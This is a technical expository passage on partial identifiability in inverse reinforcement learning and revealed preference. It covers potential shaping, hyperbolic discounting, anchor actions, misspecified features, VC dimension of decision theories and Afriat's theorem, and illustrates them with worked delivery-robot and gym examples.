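Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping at one discount factor can have different optimal policies at another. At γ = 0.95, stopping at the post office and taking the main road is worth 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8 under R, so the robot should still stop there. Under R' the same trip is worth 92 − 0.95 × 96 = 0.8, so the robot should drive straight home. The bonus of 90 for arriving at the post office cancels the later penalty of 100 when the discount factor is 0.9. At 0.95 the discounted penalty is 95, which lowers the trip's value by 5.

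A reward function altered by potential shaping still predicts the right behaviour after transition probabilities change if its rewards depend on transitions, because the robot then gets credit for the state where it actually arrives. If the observer instead uses rewards for state-action pairs, the credit for arriving has to be an average under the old probabilities, and as Rawat and Rust explain, such a reward function predicts the wrong behaviour under new ones. The copying reward is the clearest example. If the robot used to head north at some corner, heading north there still gets the highest reward after roadworks have closed the street.

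Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk by a method whose reward signal depends on the training environment. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely. With a reward function from a method that learns the shaping term separately, it developed a new way of crawling.

The theorems describe the worst case. A reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another, though a particular algorithm may still happen to choose one that does. Restricting the class of reward functions can remove much of the ambiguity, and so can watching the agent in several environments.

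Some predictions are also safe without either remedy. Suppose the city introduces a toll on one bridge, which lowers the robot's reward by 1 each time it crosses, and nothing else changes. Subtracting the toll from both the true reward function and a shaped version of it leaves two functions that still differ only by shaping, so they predict the same response to the toll. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions are robust in this way.

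### Agents that change their minds

So far, a reward t steps away has had weight γᵗ, which is called exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1 / (1 + kt) for some constant k, better fits the results of experiments on people. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what can be inferred from the behaviour of agents that do not discount exponentially.

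Their example is a person with k = 1 who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. Going home at any point gives 0. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The person has changed their mind without learning anything new. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

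For anyone else, it isn't obvious what acting optimally means. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent:

- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the best plan at each step without noticing that it won't follow it, so it buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

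With exponential discounting, resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all act the same way. The paper adds Boltzmann noise to each type and finds that the naive and sophisticated policies determine the reward function up to a generalised form of potential shaping, in which all the Q values in a state shift by the same amount Φ(s). The new rewards no longer have a simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of a run, so the proofs cover only environments in which every run ends within a fixed number of steps. There is still no exact result for the resolute agent, because its action in a state may depend on when it gets there.

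This ambiguity can do harm even if the environment stays the same. Someone who infers the preferences of a person with inconsistent plans may well want to advise them on a consistent plan, which means switching to exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate show that, for almost any environment of this kind, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the agent's discounting over the first step equals the exponential discount factor γ. Even then, the problem occurs in some environments unless the agent discounts exponentially over the whole run.

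The gym example shows how this happens. Adding 15 to the reward for buying the membership and subtracting 30 from both options at the gym makes the rewards 14 for buying, −46 for exercising and −30 for leaving. Before buying, a naive agent values the whole plan at 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1, as before. At the gym, it values exercising at −31 and leaving at −30, so leaving is still better by 1. Its behaviour is therefore unchanged. An adviser who plans with γ = 0.9 would value joining and exercising at 8.9 under the original rewards and recommend it. Under the altered rewards, the same plan is worth −3.1 and joining then leaving is worth −13, so the adviser would recommend staying at home.

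### Choosing one reward function anyway

An observer who has to act needs to pick a reward function, even if many fit the data. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli propose choosing it according to its intended use. They show that this can do better than picking arbitrarily among the reward functions that fit the data, and that the best choice need not fit the data.

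Suppose the observer starts with a finite list of candidates and two of them fit the robot's behaviour. In a new district, the robot can take a bridge, a tunnel or a ring road. The bridge is worth 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, the tunnel is worth 0 and 10, and the ring road is worth 7 under both. If the observer picks the wrong candidate, the robot loses 10. Averaging the two candidates gives the bridge and the tunnel 5 each and the ring road 7, so a robot that optimises the average takes the ring road and loses 3 whichever candidate is right. The average is safer to optimise here even if it is not on the list or does not explain the robot's past behaviour.

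Guarding against the worst case in this way requires bounded rewards. Suppose potentials and redistributed rewards are unbounded and no longer cancel in a new environment. Then for any policy the observer chooses there, some reward function that fits the old behaviour makes the loss arbitrarily large. The observer can't infer a bound from the observed policy, so has to assume one.

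## What restricting the class gains and what it risks

An observer who starts with fewer candidate reward functions ends up with fewer that fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove the general rule. If all the reward functions that fit an agent's policy agree on some question, such as how to rank every other policy, then those that remain in a smaller class agree on it too. Nor can the largest distance between two functions that fit the same policy grow when the class shrinks. (The printed proof has an inequality the wrong way round, but the claim holds, because part of a set is never wider than the whole set.)

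Shrinking the class can also reduce ambiguity by leaving only one of two functions that fit the policy but rank other policies differently. A class with a single member leaves no ambiguity, but the observer then learns nothing from the data.

The observer has to assume that the true reward function is in the smaller class and also choose an answer from that class. Skalse and Abate show that neither is enough alone. If the observer knows that the true reward is in the class but uses a method that may return any function that fits, the method can still go badly wrong in a new environment, because the ambiguity there affects every true reward, including those in the class. A method that returns only functions in the class has a different problem when the true reward could be anything: it is guaranteed to give the right answer only if all the functions that fit already agree.

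### Removing redistribution and shaping

A reward function over state-action pairs gives an action the same reward wherever it leads, so no two such functions differ by redistribution alone. Similarly, if the observer considers only functions that reward one particular transition, such as driving north from the corner below the depot and arriving at the depot, no two of them differ by potential shaping. Shaping changes the rewards of many transitions at once.

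Redistribution and shaping can still be combined when rewards are restricted to state-action pairs. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping alone keeps a reward in this class only if the potential is the same everywhere. But if the observer shapes with any potential and then averages over the next states, the result is again a function of state-action pairs, and it fits the same behaviour.

Suppose the corner at the top of the wet steps has a potential of 100 and γ = 0.9. Arriving there earns a credit of 90, and the robot gets there nine times in ten, so the average credit for taking the steps is 81. In winter it gets there only six times in ten, so the right credit would be 54. The reward function still includes 81, so it overvalues the steps by 27. Restricting the class to state-action rewards has removed 39,600 free parameters, but the remaining 100 can still make a prediction wrong.

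A smaller class may also do little for an observer who assumes the wrong transition probabilities. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this error leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged only if, for every reward function in the class, it changes the predicted policy exactly as a different value of β would.

Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't help much either. Two agents with very weak and exactly opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a tiny error in measuring the policy could lead an observer to confuse them. Requiring the squares of all the rewards to add up to a fixed number doesn't exclude such agents, because shaping can make the rewards larger without making the preferences stronger. If we add the same large shaping term to both agents' rewards, both can meet the requirement while still behaving almost identically and ranking all policies in opposite orders.

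### Linear rewards and the rank condition

For single choices, the linear class has a simple test for whether the data identify the weights. Let φ(a) list the features of option a. The log ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities is β times the difference in utility, so

log(π(a) / π(b)) = β w · (φ(a) − φ(b)).

Each pair of options the agent has chosen between gives one linear equation in the k unknowns βw₁, …, βwₖ. The equations have a unique solution exactly when the differences φ(a) − φ(b) span all k dimensions. If they don't, some non-zero vector u is at right angles to every difference, and adding u to βw doesn't change any probability.

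The four routes, scored for speed and safety, are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), D = (3, 1) and E = (1, 3). The difference between A and B is (1, −1), and the difference between D and E is (2, −2), which points in the same direction. An observer who sees only choices between A and B and between D and E learns only β(w₁ − w₂), however many times each choice is repeated.

A choice between D and A would supply the missing direction, because their difference is (2, 1). Suppose the robot takes A over B three times in four and D over A 27 times in 28. Then

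βw₁ − βw₂ = ln 3 and 2βw₁ + βw₂ = ln 27,

so βw₁ = 1.46 and βw₂ = 0.37. Speed counts four times as much as safety, and the observer can now predict choices between any two routes. For instance, the robot should take (1, 0) over (0, 2) 68 per cent of the time.

The rank condition concerns how the options vary, so a long list of features can easily fail it. If every route the robot could take crosses exactly one bridge, its choices contain no information about how much it minds bridges.

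If β is known, the noisy policy in a sequence of choices identifies the weights if and only if no weighted sum of the features amounts to averaged potential shaping, apart from the sum whose weights are all zero. Some natural features violate this condition. An engineer might include a feature for progress, defined as γ times the closeness of the next corner to the depot minus the closeness of the present one. This is potential shaping with closeness as the potential, so the feature's weight has no effect on behaviour. The weight on a fixed penalty per step also has no effect if the run never ends.

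### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the true reward depends only on where the robot is, an observer can often recover it up to a constant. Kang gives the exact condition for an agent whose Q values take its later noise into account. Averaged shaping adds

Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a)Φ(s')

to the reward, and the result is still a function of states only if the sum is the same for every action. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant exactly when the only potentials with this property are constant.

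A street grid can fail this test if every move takes the robot to a neighbouring corner. With the corners coloured black and white like a chessboard, the robot alternates between the two colours. If γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at each black corner and subtracting 1/0.9 at each white one doesn't change the robot's choices. From a black corner, the changes cancel in pairs, because 1 − 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 0, and from a white corner, every route loses the same 1/0.9. Someone reading the new rewards might still conclude that the robot likes black corners.

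If the robot can wait at even one corner, this ambiguity disappears. Waiting keeps the robot on the same colour and moving takes it to the other colour, so the change in rewards would affect its choice.

The condition is harder to check when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to X or Y with equal probability and another always leads to Z. If X, Y and Z have potentials of 0, 2 and 1, the average potential is the same after either action, so this choice does not rule out those potentials, even though the two actions never lead to the same state.

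### Rewards that stay the same over time

A deadline can also help an observer separate immediate rewards from later ones. On its last step, the robot considers only the immediate reward and any reward for where it finishes. If the observer knows that final reward, they can infer the differences between immediate rewards at each corner from the last choice. On the step before, the robot also considers where it will be for the last step. If the reward function is the same on both steps, any change in its choices must come from the value of those positions.

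Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out when this identifies the reward up to a constant in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Roughly, the robot must be able to reach every state by the deadline, and its possible action sequences must divide its time among the states in enough different ways. In an environment without chance, it is enough that the robot can wait at its starting point and the deadline is longer than the trip to the farthest state. If the district is a 10 by 10 grid and the robot starts in one corner, the farthest point is 18 moves away, so 19 steps are enough.

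If the reward may change at every step, this argument fails, because the observer can explain any change in behaviour as a change in reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try two weaker assumptions. The first, sparsity, is that the reward seldom changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest possible reward changes.

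They tested it on a grid of 25 squares, with runs of 50 steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. It did equally well with a policy estimated from 8 million runs, but with 1 million it found an average of 3.5, and with 200,000 only 1.1. An agent whose reward changes often would look steadier than it is, as would any agent the observer hasn't watched for long enough.

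The other assumption, low rank, is that the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer doesn't need to know. If the rewards for each moment form the columns of a matrix, the rank of that matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

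In their test, the value the agent placed on home and water drifted over time. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to predict its behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. The average log-likelihoods were −1.252 and −1.244, close to the true reward's −1.250 and −1.222. Two other methods scored between −1.28 and −1.35.

This is encouraging, but the true reward satisfied the assumption by design. The features are also not unique, since replacing "home" and "water" with their sum and difference can give the same rewards, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

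### Actions with a known reward

Economists often deal with shaping by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor, and assuming that they know its reward. In John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang sets out a proof, due to Magnac and Thesmar, that an anchor is enough to identify the rewards of all the other actions. It applies to the noisy agent whose Q values take its later noise into account. Once the observer knows V(s), the value of being in each state, the policy determines every reward. With β = 1,

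R(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a)V(s').

The anchor supplies the missing V. Setting the reward of the anchor action a₀ to 0 gives

V(s) = γ Σ P(s' | s, a₀)V(s') − ln π(a₀ | s),

and exactly one function V satisfies this equation in every state.

Suppose the robot moves between two corners, X and Y, and the anchor action is waiting. At X it waits half the time and otherwise drives to Y. At Y it waits 80 per cent of the time and otherwise drives to X. Since waiting leaves the robot where it is, the second equation simplifies to V(s) = −ln π(wait | s) / (1 − γ), which is 6.93 at X and 2.23 at Y when γ = 0.9. The first equation then gives a reward of 4.23 for driving from X to Y and −5.62 for driving back.

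Suppose there is a charging point at Y, so waiting there is really worth 1. The same behaviour then leads to very different rewards.

| | Waiting at Y is worth 0 | Waiting at Y is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being at X | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Value of being at Y | 2.23 | 12.23 |
| Reward for driving from X to Y | 4.23 | −4.77 |
| Reward for driving from Y to X | −5.62 | 4.38 |

A mistake of 1 about a single anchor has reversed the sign of both driving rewards. Both columns fit the robot's behaviour perfectly, so watching it in these streets, for however long, would not reveal the mistake. The columns give different predictions if roadworks start turning the robot back to X every time it sets out for Y. If the reward for setting out stays the same, an observer using the first column predicts that the robot will set out 99 per cent of the time, and one using the second predicts less than 1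 per cent.

The observer also needs the right transition probabilities and discount factor, and enough data on the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) compares its method, GenPQR, with an earlier one, DeepPQR, which learns a key quantity only from occasions when the agent took the anchor action. With the number of runs fixed at 2,500, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced the anchor's appearances from about 6,400 to 800. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error was above 4, while that of GenPQR, which uses data from every action, stayed below 0.5.

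### Does a normalisation add knowledge?

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. Every policy that gives each action some probability fits exactly one reward function, whatever numbers the observer assigns to the anchors. Unlike a true restriction, the assumption rules out no behaviour, so no behaviour in that environment can show it to be wrong.

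The robot's policy supplies 300 independent numbers, but a state-only reward function has only 100 parameters, so most policies don't fit any function in that class. If the robot's policy does fit one, the observer has some evidence that rewards depend only on the state. An anchor, by contrast, fixes 100 of the 400 state-action rewards, and the remaining 300 can match any policy.

The anchor doesn't affect how policies compare in the old environment, because all the reward functions that fit the noisy policy rank policies the same way there. An observer comparing two delivery plans in the same streets can therefore use ln π(a | s) as the reward, a shortcut that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes. The anchor does matter when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the rewards themselves.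 In those cases, an observer who set the anchor rewards to zero for convenience has assumed something about the agent without evidence.

The number can also come from what the observer actually knows. GenPQR works with any constraint that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state, so it doesn't need a single anchor action, and the observer may be able to measure that average. In one simulation with 20 actions, one record showed what the agent did, without rewards, and another showed the rewards earned in each state, without actions. The average constraint could be identified from the two records together but not from either alone.

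With 5,000 runs in the second record, the mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using a correct anchor and only the first record. With 100 runs, the second record made no clear difference. The normalisation here contains information that was not in the agent's choices, and it is as reliable as the measurements it is based on.

### When the agent cares about something else

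All the restrictions so far can mislead the observer if the true utility function doesn't satisfy them. Suppose the observer scores routes only for speed and safety, but the robot also dislikes tolls. With β = 1, its utility is

1 × speed + 2 × safety − 1.5 × toll.

In this district, the toll on each route happens to equal its safety score. The utility of every route the observer sees therefore equals 1 × speed + 0.5 × safety. The linear model fits perfectly, and the observer concludes from its weights that speed counts twice as much as safety, when in fact safety counts twice as much as speed.

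The robot takes A over B 62 per cent of the time, as the model predicts. If the city abolishes tolls, the observer will expect no change, but the robot will take B 73 per cent of the time. More data from the old district would not help, because the toll and the safety score always vary together there. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned more generally in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a model can predict observed actions well and still be wrong about the preferences behind them.

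Sometimes, though, omitting a feature causes a detectable error. Suppose a different robot chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time, so the linear model again predicts that it will choose D over E 90 per cent of the time. But only D has a toll, and the robot dislikes tolls so much that it chooses D just 10 per cent of the time. No pair of weights fits both rates.

A standard fitting method will still return an answer. If the data contain equal numbers of both choices, the maximum-likelihood estimate is β(w₁ − w₂) = −0.47. The fitted model predicts that the robot takes A over B 39 per cent of the time and D over E 28 per cent, both wrong. It also gives safety more weight than speed, although this robot cares more about speed. A hundred times as much data would produce the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

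Comparing averages would not reveal the problem either. Rawat and Rust explain that a maximum-likelihood fit of this kind always matches the average features of the observed behaviour. The fitted robot's routes therefore have exactly the right speed and safety on average, even though it gets each choice wrong.

One warning sign is that the robot looks less decisive than it is. The observer would estimate β(w₁ − w₂) at 1.10 from the choice between A and B alone, and at −1.10 from the choice between D and E alone. The joint estimate is less than half as large in magnitude, because the two choices pull it in opposite directions.

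Andreea Bobu and colleagues used this effect in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). People showed a robot arm how to do a task, or pushed it as it moved, and the robot estimated β along with the weights. If no weights in its class explained a person's input well, the robot estimated a low β and adjusted its beliefs less. In later work, Bobu and other colleagues had people teach the robot a missing feature by guiding its arm from positions where the feature was strong to positions where it was weak.

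However, a clumsy person can also produce a low β, even when the robot's features are complete. In the district where tolls match safety scores, β looks normal even though the weights are wrong.

### Neural networks bring the problem back

Replacing the linear formula with a neural network means the designer doesn't need to guess the right shape. Suppose the network still receives only speed and safety. All four routes have different scores, so a large enough network can assign each one any utility. It can fit the 75 per cent and the 10 per cent exactly by treating (3, 1) as an unattractive combination of speed and safety. The exact fit gives no warning that the toll is missing from the inputs, and if the city moves the toll from D to E, the network will still predict that the robot avoids D.

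Giving the network more inputs makes omissions less likely but brings back the other ambiguities. A large network that takes the state and the action as inputs can represent the action-copying reward ln π(a | s) and closely approximate every averaged shaping of the true reward. These rewards all fit the policy equally well. Training will produce one of them, for reasons that may have little to do with what the agent wants.

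Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the simulated ant that learned to crawl, tries to separate the reward from the shaping. One part of the system imitates the expert, while another learns to tell the imitator's steps from the expert's. The second part scores each step with the formula

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Kang shows that once the imitation is perfect, this score equals ln π(a | s). The method has then learned the expert's choice probabilities, which the observer could have estimated directly, and the question is whether there is only one way to split them into g and h.

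There is only one way, up to a constant, if four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- Actions have certain outcomes.
- The possible moves connect the states well enough, which the chessboard streets without waiting do not.
- Training reaches the exact solution.

If g may also depend on the action, any h will work, because g can be adjusted to compensate. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula may be unable to match ln π(a | s) at all, because the score depends on where the robot lands and the policy does not.

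Researchers can still combine a flexible network with an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serialised fiction, in which a network estimated rewards from the text of the chapters. Readers could stop at any point, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero, which let them separate how much readers enjoyed a chapter from how much they looked forward to the next one. The assumption would fail if, for example, people had better things to do on some evenings than on others and the model left this out. The model would then underestimate how much people enjoyed the chapters they read on busy evenings.

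## How many choices it takes to refute or learn a utility function

Restricting the class of candidate utility functions reduces ambiguity and also makes it possible for an agent's choices to rule out the whole class, as happened when no pair of weights fitted the robot that avoided the toll on route D. Learning theory defines a number that measures how soon this can happen and roughly how many choices an observer needs to see to predict new ones.

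### The theorist and the editor

Basu and Echenique (2020) introduce this number with a story in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*. Alice, a theorist, believes that people's preferences belong to a certain class. She writes a questionnaire in which each question offers two options. After a subject answers it, she looks for a preference in the class that matches all the answers. She can't tamper with the answers, but she chooses the questions. Bob, a journal editor, suspects that she chose questions to which any answers would fit her theory.

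A class shatters a questionnaire if every possible pattern of answers matches some member of the class. No answers to such a questionnaire could refute the class, so Bob should give no weight to Alice's success with it. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire that the class shatters. If it is 10, Bob can insist on 11 questions, and then at least one pattern of answers would refute the class, whichever questions Alice chose. If it is infinite, the class shatters some questionnaire of every length, so no length is enough to reassure Bob.

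### Counting answer patterns

Suppose an agent's utility for a route is w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety. Alice asks the agent three questions, each a choice between a left-hand and a right-hand route. The left-hand route's (speed, safety) scores exceed the right-hand route's by (1, 0) in the first question, (0, 1) in the second and (1, 1) in the third. Ignoring ties, the answers depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, respectively. The sum is positive if both weights are positive and negative if both are negative, so two of the eight possible patterns of answers can't occur. Each of the other six occurs for some weights.

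The three questions could involve six different routes, for example (2, 1) against (1, 1), (3, 2) against (3, 1), and (2, 3) against (1, 2). If the class contains every utility function over routes, all eight patterns of answers are possible. Because no route appears in two questions, the observer can fit any pattern by assigning a utility of 1 to each chosen route and 0 to each rejected route.

With k features, the VC dimension is at most k. Any k + 1 difference vectors d₁, …, dₖ₊₁ are linearly dependent, so some numbers c₁, …, cₖ₊₁, not all zero, satisfy

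c₁d₁ + … + cₖ₊₁dₖ₊₁ = 0.

If the agent picked the left-hand option wherever cᵢ is positive and the right-hand one wherever cᵢ is negative, each product cᵢ(w · dᵢ) with a non-zero cᵢ would be positive. But the products must add up to zero, so no weights give this pattern of choices, and the class cannot shatter k + 1 questions.

For an unrestricted utility function over n options, the VC dimension is n − 1. In the proof, each option is a dot, and each question is a line between the two options it compares. An answer turns the line into an arrow. If the lines form no closed loop, the arrows can't form a cycle, so every pattern of answers fits some ranking. If the lines form a loop, no ranking fits the pattern in which all the loop's arrows point the same way round. n dots can have at most n − 1 lines between them without a loop. *Semantic Sort* (2013) gives this proof and credits it to Kira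 Radinsky and Nir Ailon.

An unrestricted utility function over the delivery robot's 100 corners therefore has VC dimension 99 when the questions ask which corner it would rather end up at. Over the robot's 10²⁶ ten-step histories, the VC dimension is about 10²⁶, which is more questions than anyone could ask. Both figures are for the least helpful sets of questions. Three questions are enough to refute the unrestricted class if the subject prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

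Basu and Echenique point out that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, so the number of parameters in a model is not a reliable guide to its VC dimension. For example, suppose option x has utility sin(wx), and an agent compares each of the options 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on with option 0, whose utility is always 0. For any finite pattern of answers, some value of w produces it.

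Bob should also care how many patterns of answers the class rules out. With two features, only the direction of the weights matters, and each direction is a point on a circle. Each question cuts the circle at two opposite points, so m questions divide it into at most 2m arcs, each of which gives one pattern. Random answers to three questions would fit the linear class 75 per cent of the time. With ten questions, at most 20 of the 1,024 patterns fit, or about 2 per cent. Sauer's lemma implies that a class of VC dimension 10 can match at most one pattern in 84,000 on a questionnaire of 50 questions.

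All this assumes that the agent never chooses by mistake. A Boltzmann-rational agent has some probability of giving any pattern of answers, so its choices can make a class of utility functions look very unlikely but can't strictly rule it out.

### Three theories of betting

Basu and Echenique apply the idea to theories of choice under uncertainty. Suppose ten horses run a race. Each possible winner is a state of the world, and a bet specifies a payoff in each state. Under expected utility, the subject assigns each horse a probability of winning and picks the bet with the higher expected payoff. This is a linear class with the probabilities as weights, and its VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states. Eleven questions about the race are enough to satisfy Bob.

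Basu and Echenique give the dimension as exactly the number of states, which is one too high. With ten horses, their questionnaire amounts to asking, for each horse, whether the subject would rather have 10 if it wins or 1 for certain. Nobody can strictly prefer the certain payment all ten times, because then every horse would have less than a one in ten chance of winning and the chances could not add up to 1. The same constraint rules out some pattern of answers to any set of ten questions. The dimension still grows linearly with the number of states.

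Two choices can refute expected utility, as in an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone might prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Under expected utility, the first preference implies that the person thinks red is likelier than black, and the second implies the opposite. Economists developed two more flexible theories to allow for this dislike of unknown odds.

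In Choquet expected utility, the subject gives each event a weight. The weights need not add up as probabilities do, but an event can't weigh less than any part of it. In a race with ten horses, there are 252 groups of five. For each group, the subject is offered a bet that pays ½ if one of the five wins and loses ½ otherwise, and accepts if the weight of that event is at least ½. No group contains another, so the 252 weights can fall on either side of ½ in any combination, and every pattern of answers is consistent with the theory. With 20 horses there are 184,756 such bets. The number of questions for which every pattern is consistent has an upper bound, which Basu and Echenique credit to Burkhard Schipper, of 1,025 for ten horses and just over a million for twenty.

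Max-min expected utility supposes that the subject has a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by its worst expected payoff. With three or more states, its VC dimension is infinite. One way to see why is to offer bets that pay

r, 1 − r² and r² − r

in the three states, for as many different values of r between 0 and 1 as Alice likes. For any t between 0 and 1 and a small ε, consider the belief with probabilities proportional to (1 − t)² − ε, t² − ε and 1 + t² − ε. Under it, the expected payoff of bet r is a positive multiple of (r − t)² − ε, which is negative only when r is very close to t. So for each bet, there is a belief under which that bet loses money and none of the others does. A max-min subject rejects a bet if any belief in the set makes it a loser, and one can therefore produce any pattern of acceptances by putting the right beliefs in the set. This needs three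 states, and with only two the dimension is 2.

These figures assume that the subject is risk-neutral, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same utility. If the observer also had to infer a utility function for money, all the dimensions would be larger. Restrictions on the theories reduce them. For example, the VC dimension of the max-min theory becomes finite if the set of beliefs is a polytope with a limited number of corners. Basu and Echenique conclude that evidence for such flexible theories is credible only with extra assumptions of this kind or precise knowledge of how the experimenter chose the questions.

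### From refuting to predicting

A utility function that fits past choices may still be useless for predicting new ones. For example, a reward function that just copies the agent's observed actions can't predict what the agent will do at corners the observer has not watched.

The standard way to make this precise is *probably approximately correct* learning. Some fixed but unknown process draws the choice problems at random, and the true preference is in the class. The observer wants a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, will mispredict no more than a share ε of new problems from the same process. A class allows this, with a sample size that works for every true preference and every such process, if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. The number of choices the best rule needs is then of the order of

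(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Leaving aside a constant factor, learning a class of dimension 10 with 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence takes about 260 choices, and learning one of dimension 252 takes about 5,100. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) distinguishes this bound from the one for an observer who returns an arbitrary function that fits the data. The latter bound multiplies the dimension d by log(1/ε), where ε is the error.

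The guarantee covers predictions, not weights, and it holds only while the choice problems come from the same source. In the district where every toll equalled the safety score, 260 choices would have been more than enough to predict the robot's behaviour, but only until the city abolished the tolls. 260 is also the wrong count for someone who only has to check a utility function that is already written down.

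Chase and Prasad show that restricting discount factors to a formula can make the VC dimension much smaller. They consider plans that pay out over T periods, where the agent multiplies each payment by a discount factor and adds up the results. If the factors can be any decreasing sequence, the VC dimension is at least T − 1. If the agent discounts exponentially, with a single factor γ, the VC dimension grows only like the logarithm of T.

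The proof counts sign changes. The difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in γ of degree at most T − 1, so the agent's answer to any one question changes at most T − 1 times as γ rises from 0 to 1. Across n questions, this allows at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers. To shatter the questionnaire, the class must produce all 2ⁿ patterns. With 101 periods, ten questions would require 1,024 patterns, but at most 1,001 are possible. The dimension is therefore at most 9, compared with at least 100 for unrestricted discounting. The dimension for hyperbolic discounting grows at the same rate as for exponential discounting. An observer who can choose the questions can learn γ faster, since each well-chosen comparison halves the range of possible values and ten of them narrow it to about a thousandth.

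### Afriat's theorem and shopping data

Narrowing a class does not always make it easier to refute, and Afriat's theorem is the best-known example. As Dziewulski and colleagues state it, a finite record of purchases fits a continuous and increasing utility function unless its revealed preferences form a cycle in which at least one rejected basket was cheaper than the one bought.

The proof constructs the utility function. Let xᵢ be the basket bought on day i at prices pᵢ. If there is no such cycle, one can find numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that

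uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

for every pair of days. The function u(x) that takes the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ · (x − xᵢ) then fits every purchase.

Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves 2, and a shopper spends 5 on three apples and a loaf. The next day the prices swap and the shopper spends 5 on one apple and three loaves. On each day the other day's basket would have cost 7, so there is no cycle. The construction gives, up to a constant, the smaller of apples + 2 × loaves and 2 × apples + loaves. On the first day, the shopper's basket scores 5 on this function, and no basket costing 5 or less scores higher. The same holds on the second day.

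The smallest of several linear functions is always concave, so any finite record that fits some increasing utility function also fits a concave one. Concavity means, roughly, that the shopper likes mixtures at least as much as extremes. That is a real restriction on preferences, but Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012) point out that shopping records of this kind cannot refute it without refuting utility maximisation altogether. (Infinite records can.)

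The reason is that a shopper with a straight budget line never buys the mixtures that a concave function would overrate. Someone whose utility is apples² + loaves² dislikes mixing and always spends everything on the cheaper food. Someone whose utility is apples + loaves does the same, apart from ties when the prices are equal, so no prices or budgets will separate the two. A single choice between three apples and a basket of two apples and two loaves would separate them, because the mixed basket scores 4 against 3 under the sum but 8 against 9 under the sum of squares.

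Afriat's theorem is useful for rationalising a record of choices but discouraging for predicting new ones. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra, who first treated shopping data as a learning problem in 2006, showed that the class of all increasing utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for predicting quantities. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, add that assuming concavity does not make the class learnable. They also note that utility functions built from a record tend to be as long as the record, which is a sign of overfitting. Afriat's function resembles the action-copying reward in this respect.

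Beigman and Vohra's remedy was to assume that the shopper's purchases don't jump too much. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) uses a version in which purchases change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in prices and income. Yesterday's purchases then help predict today's, as long as prices have not moved far.

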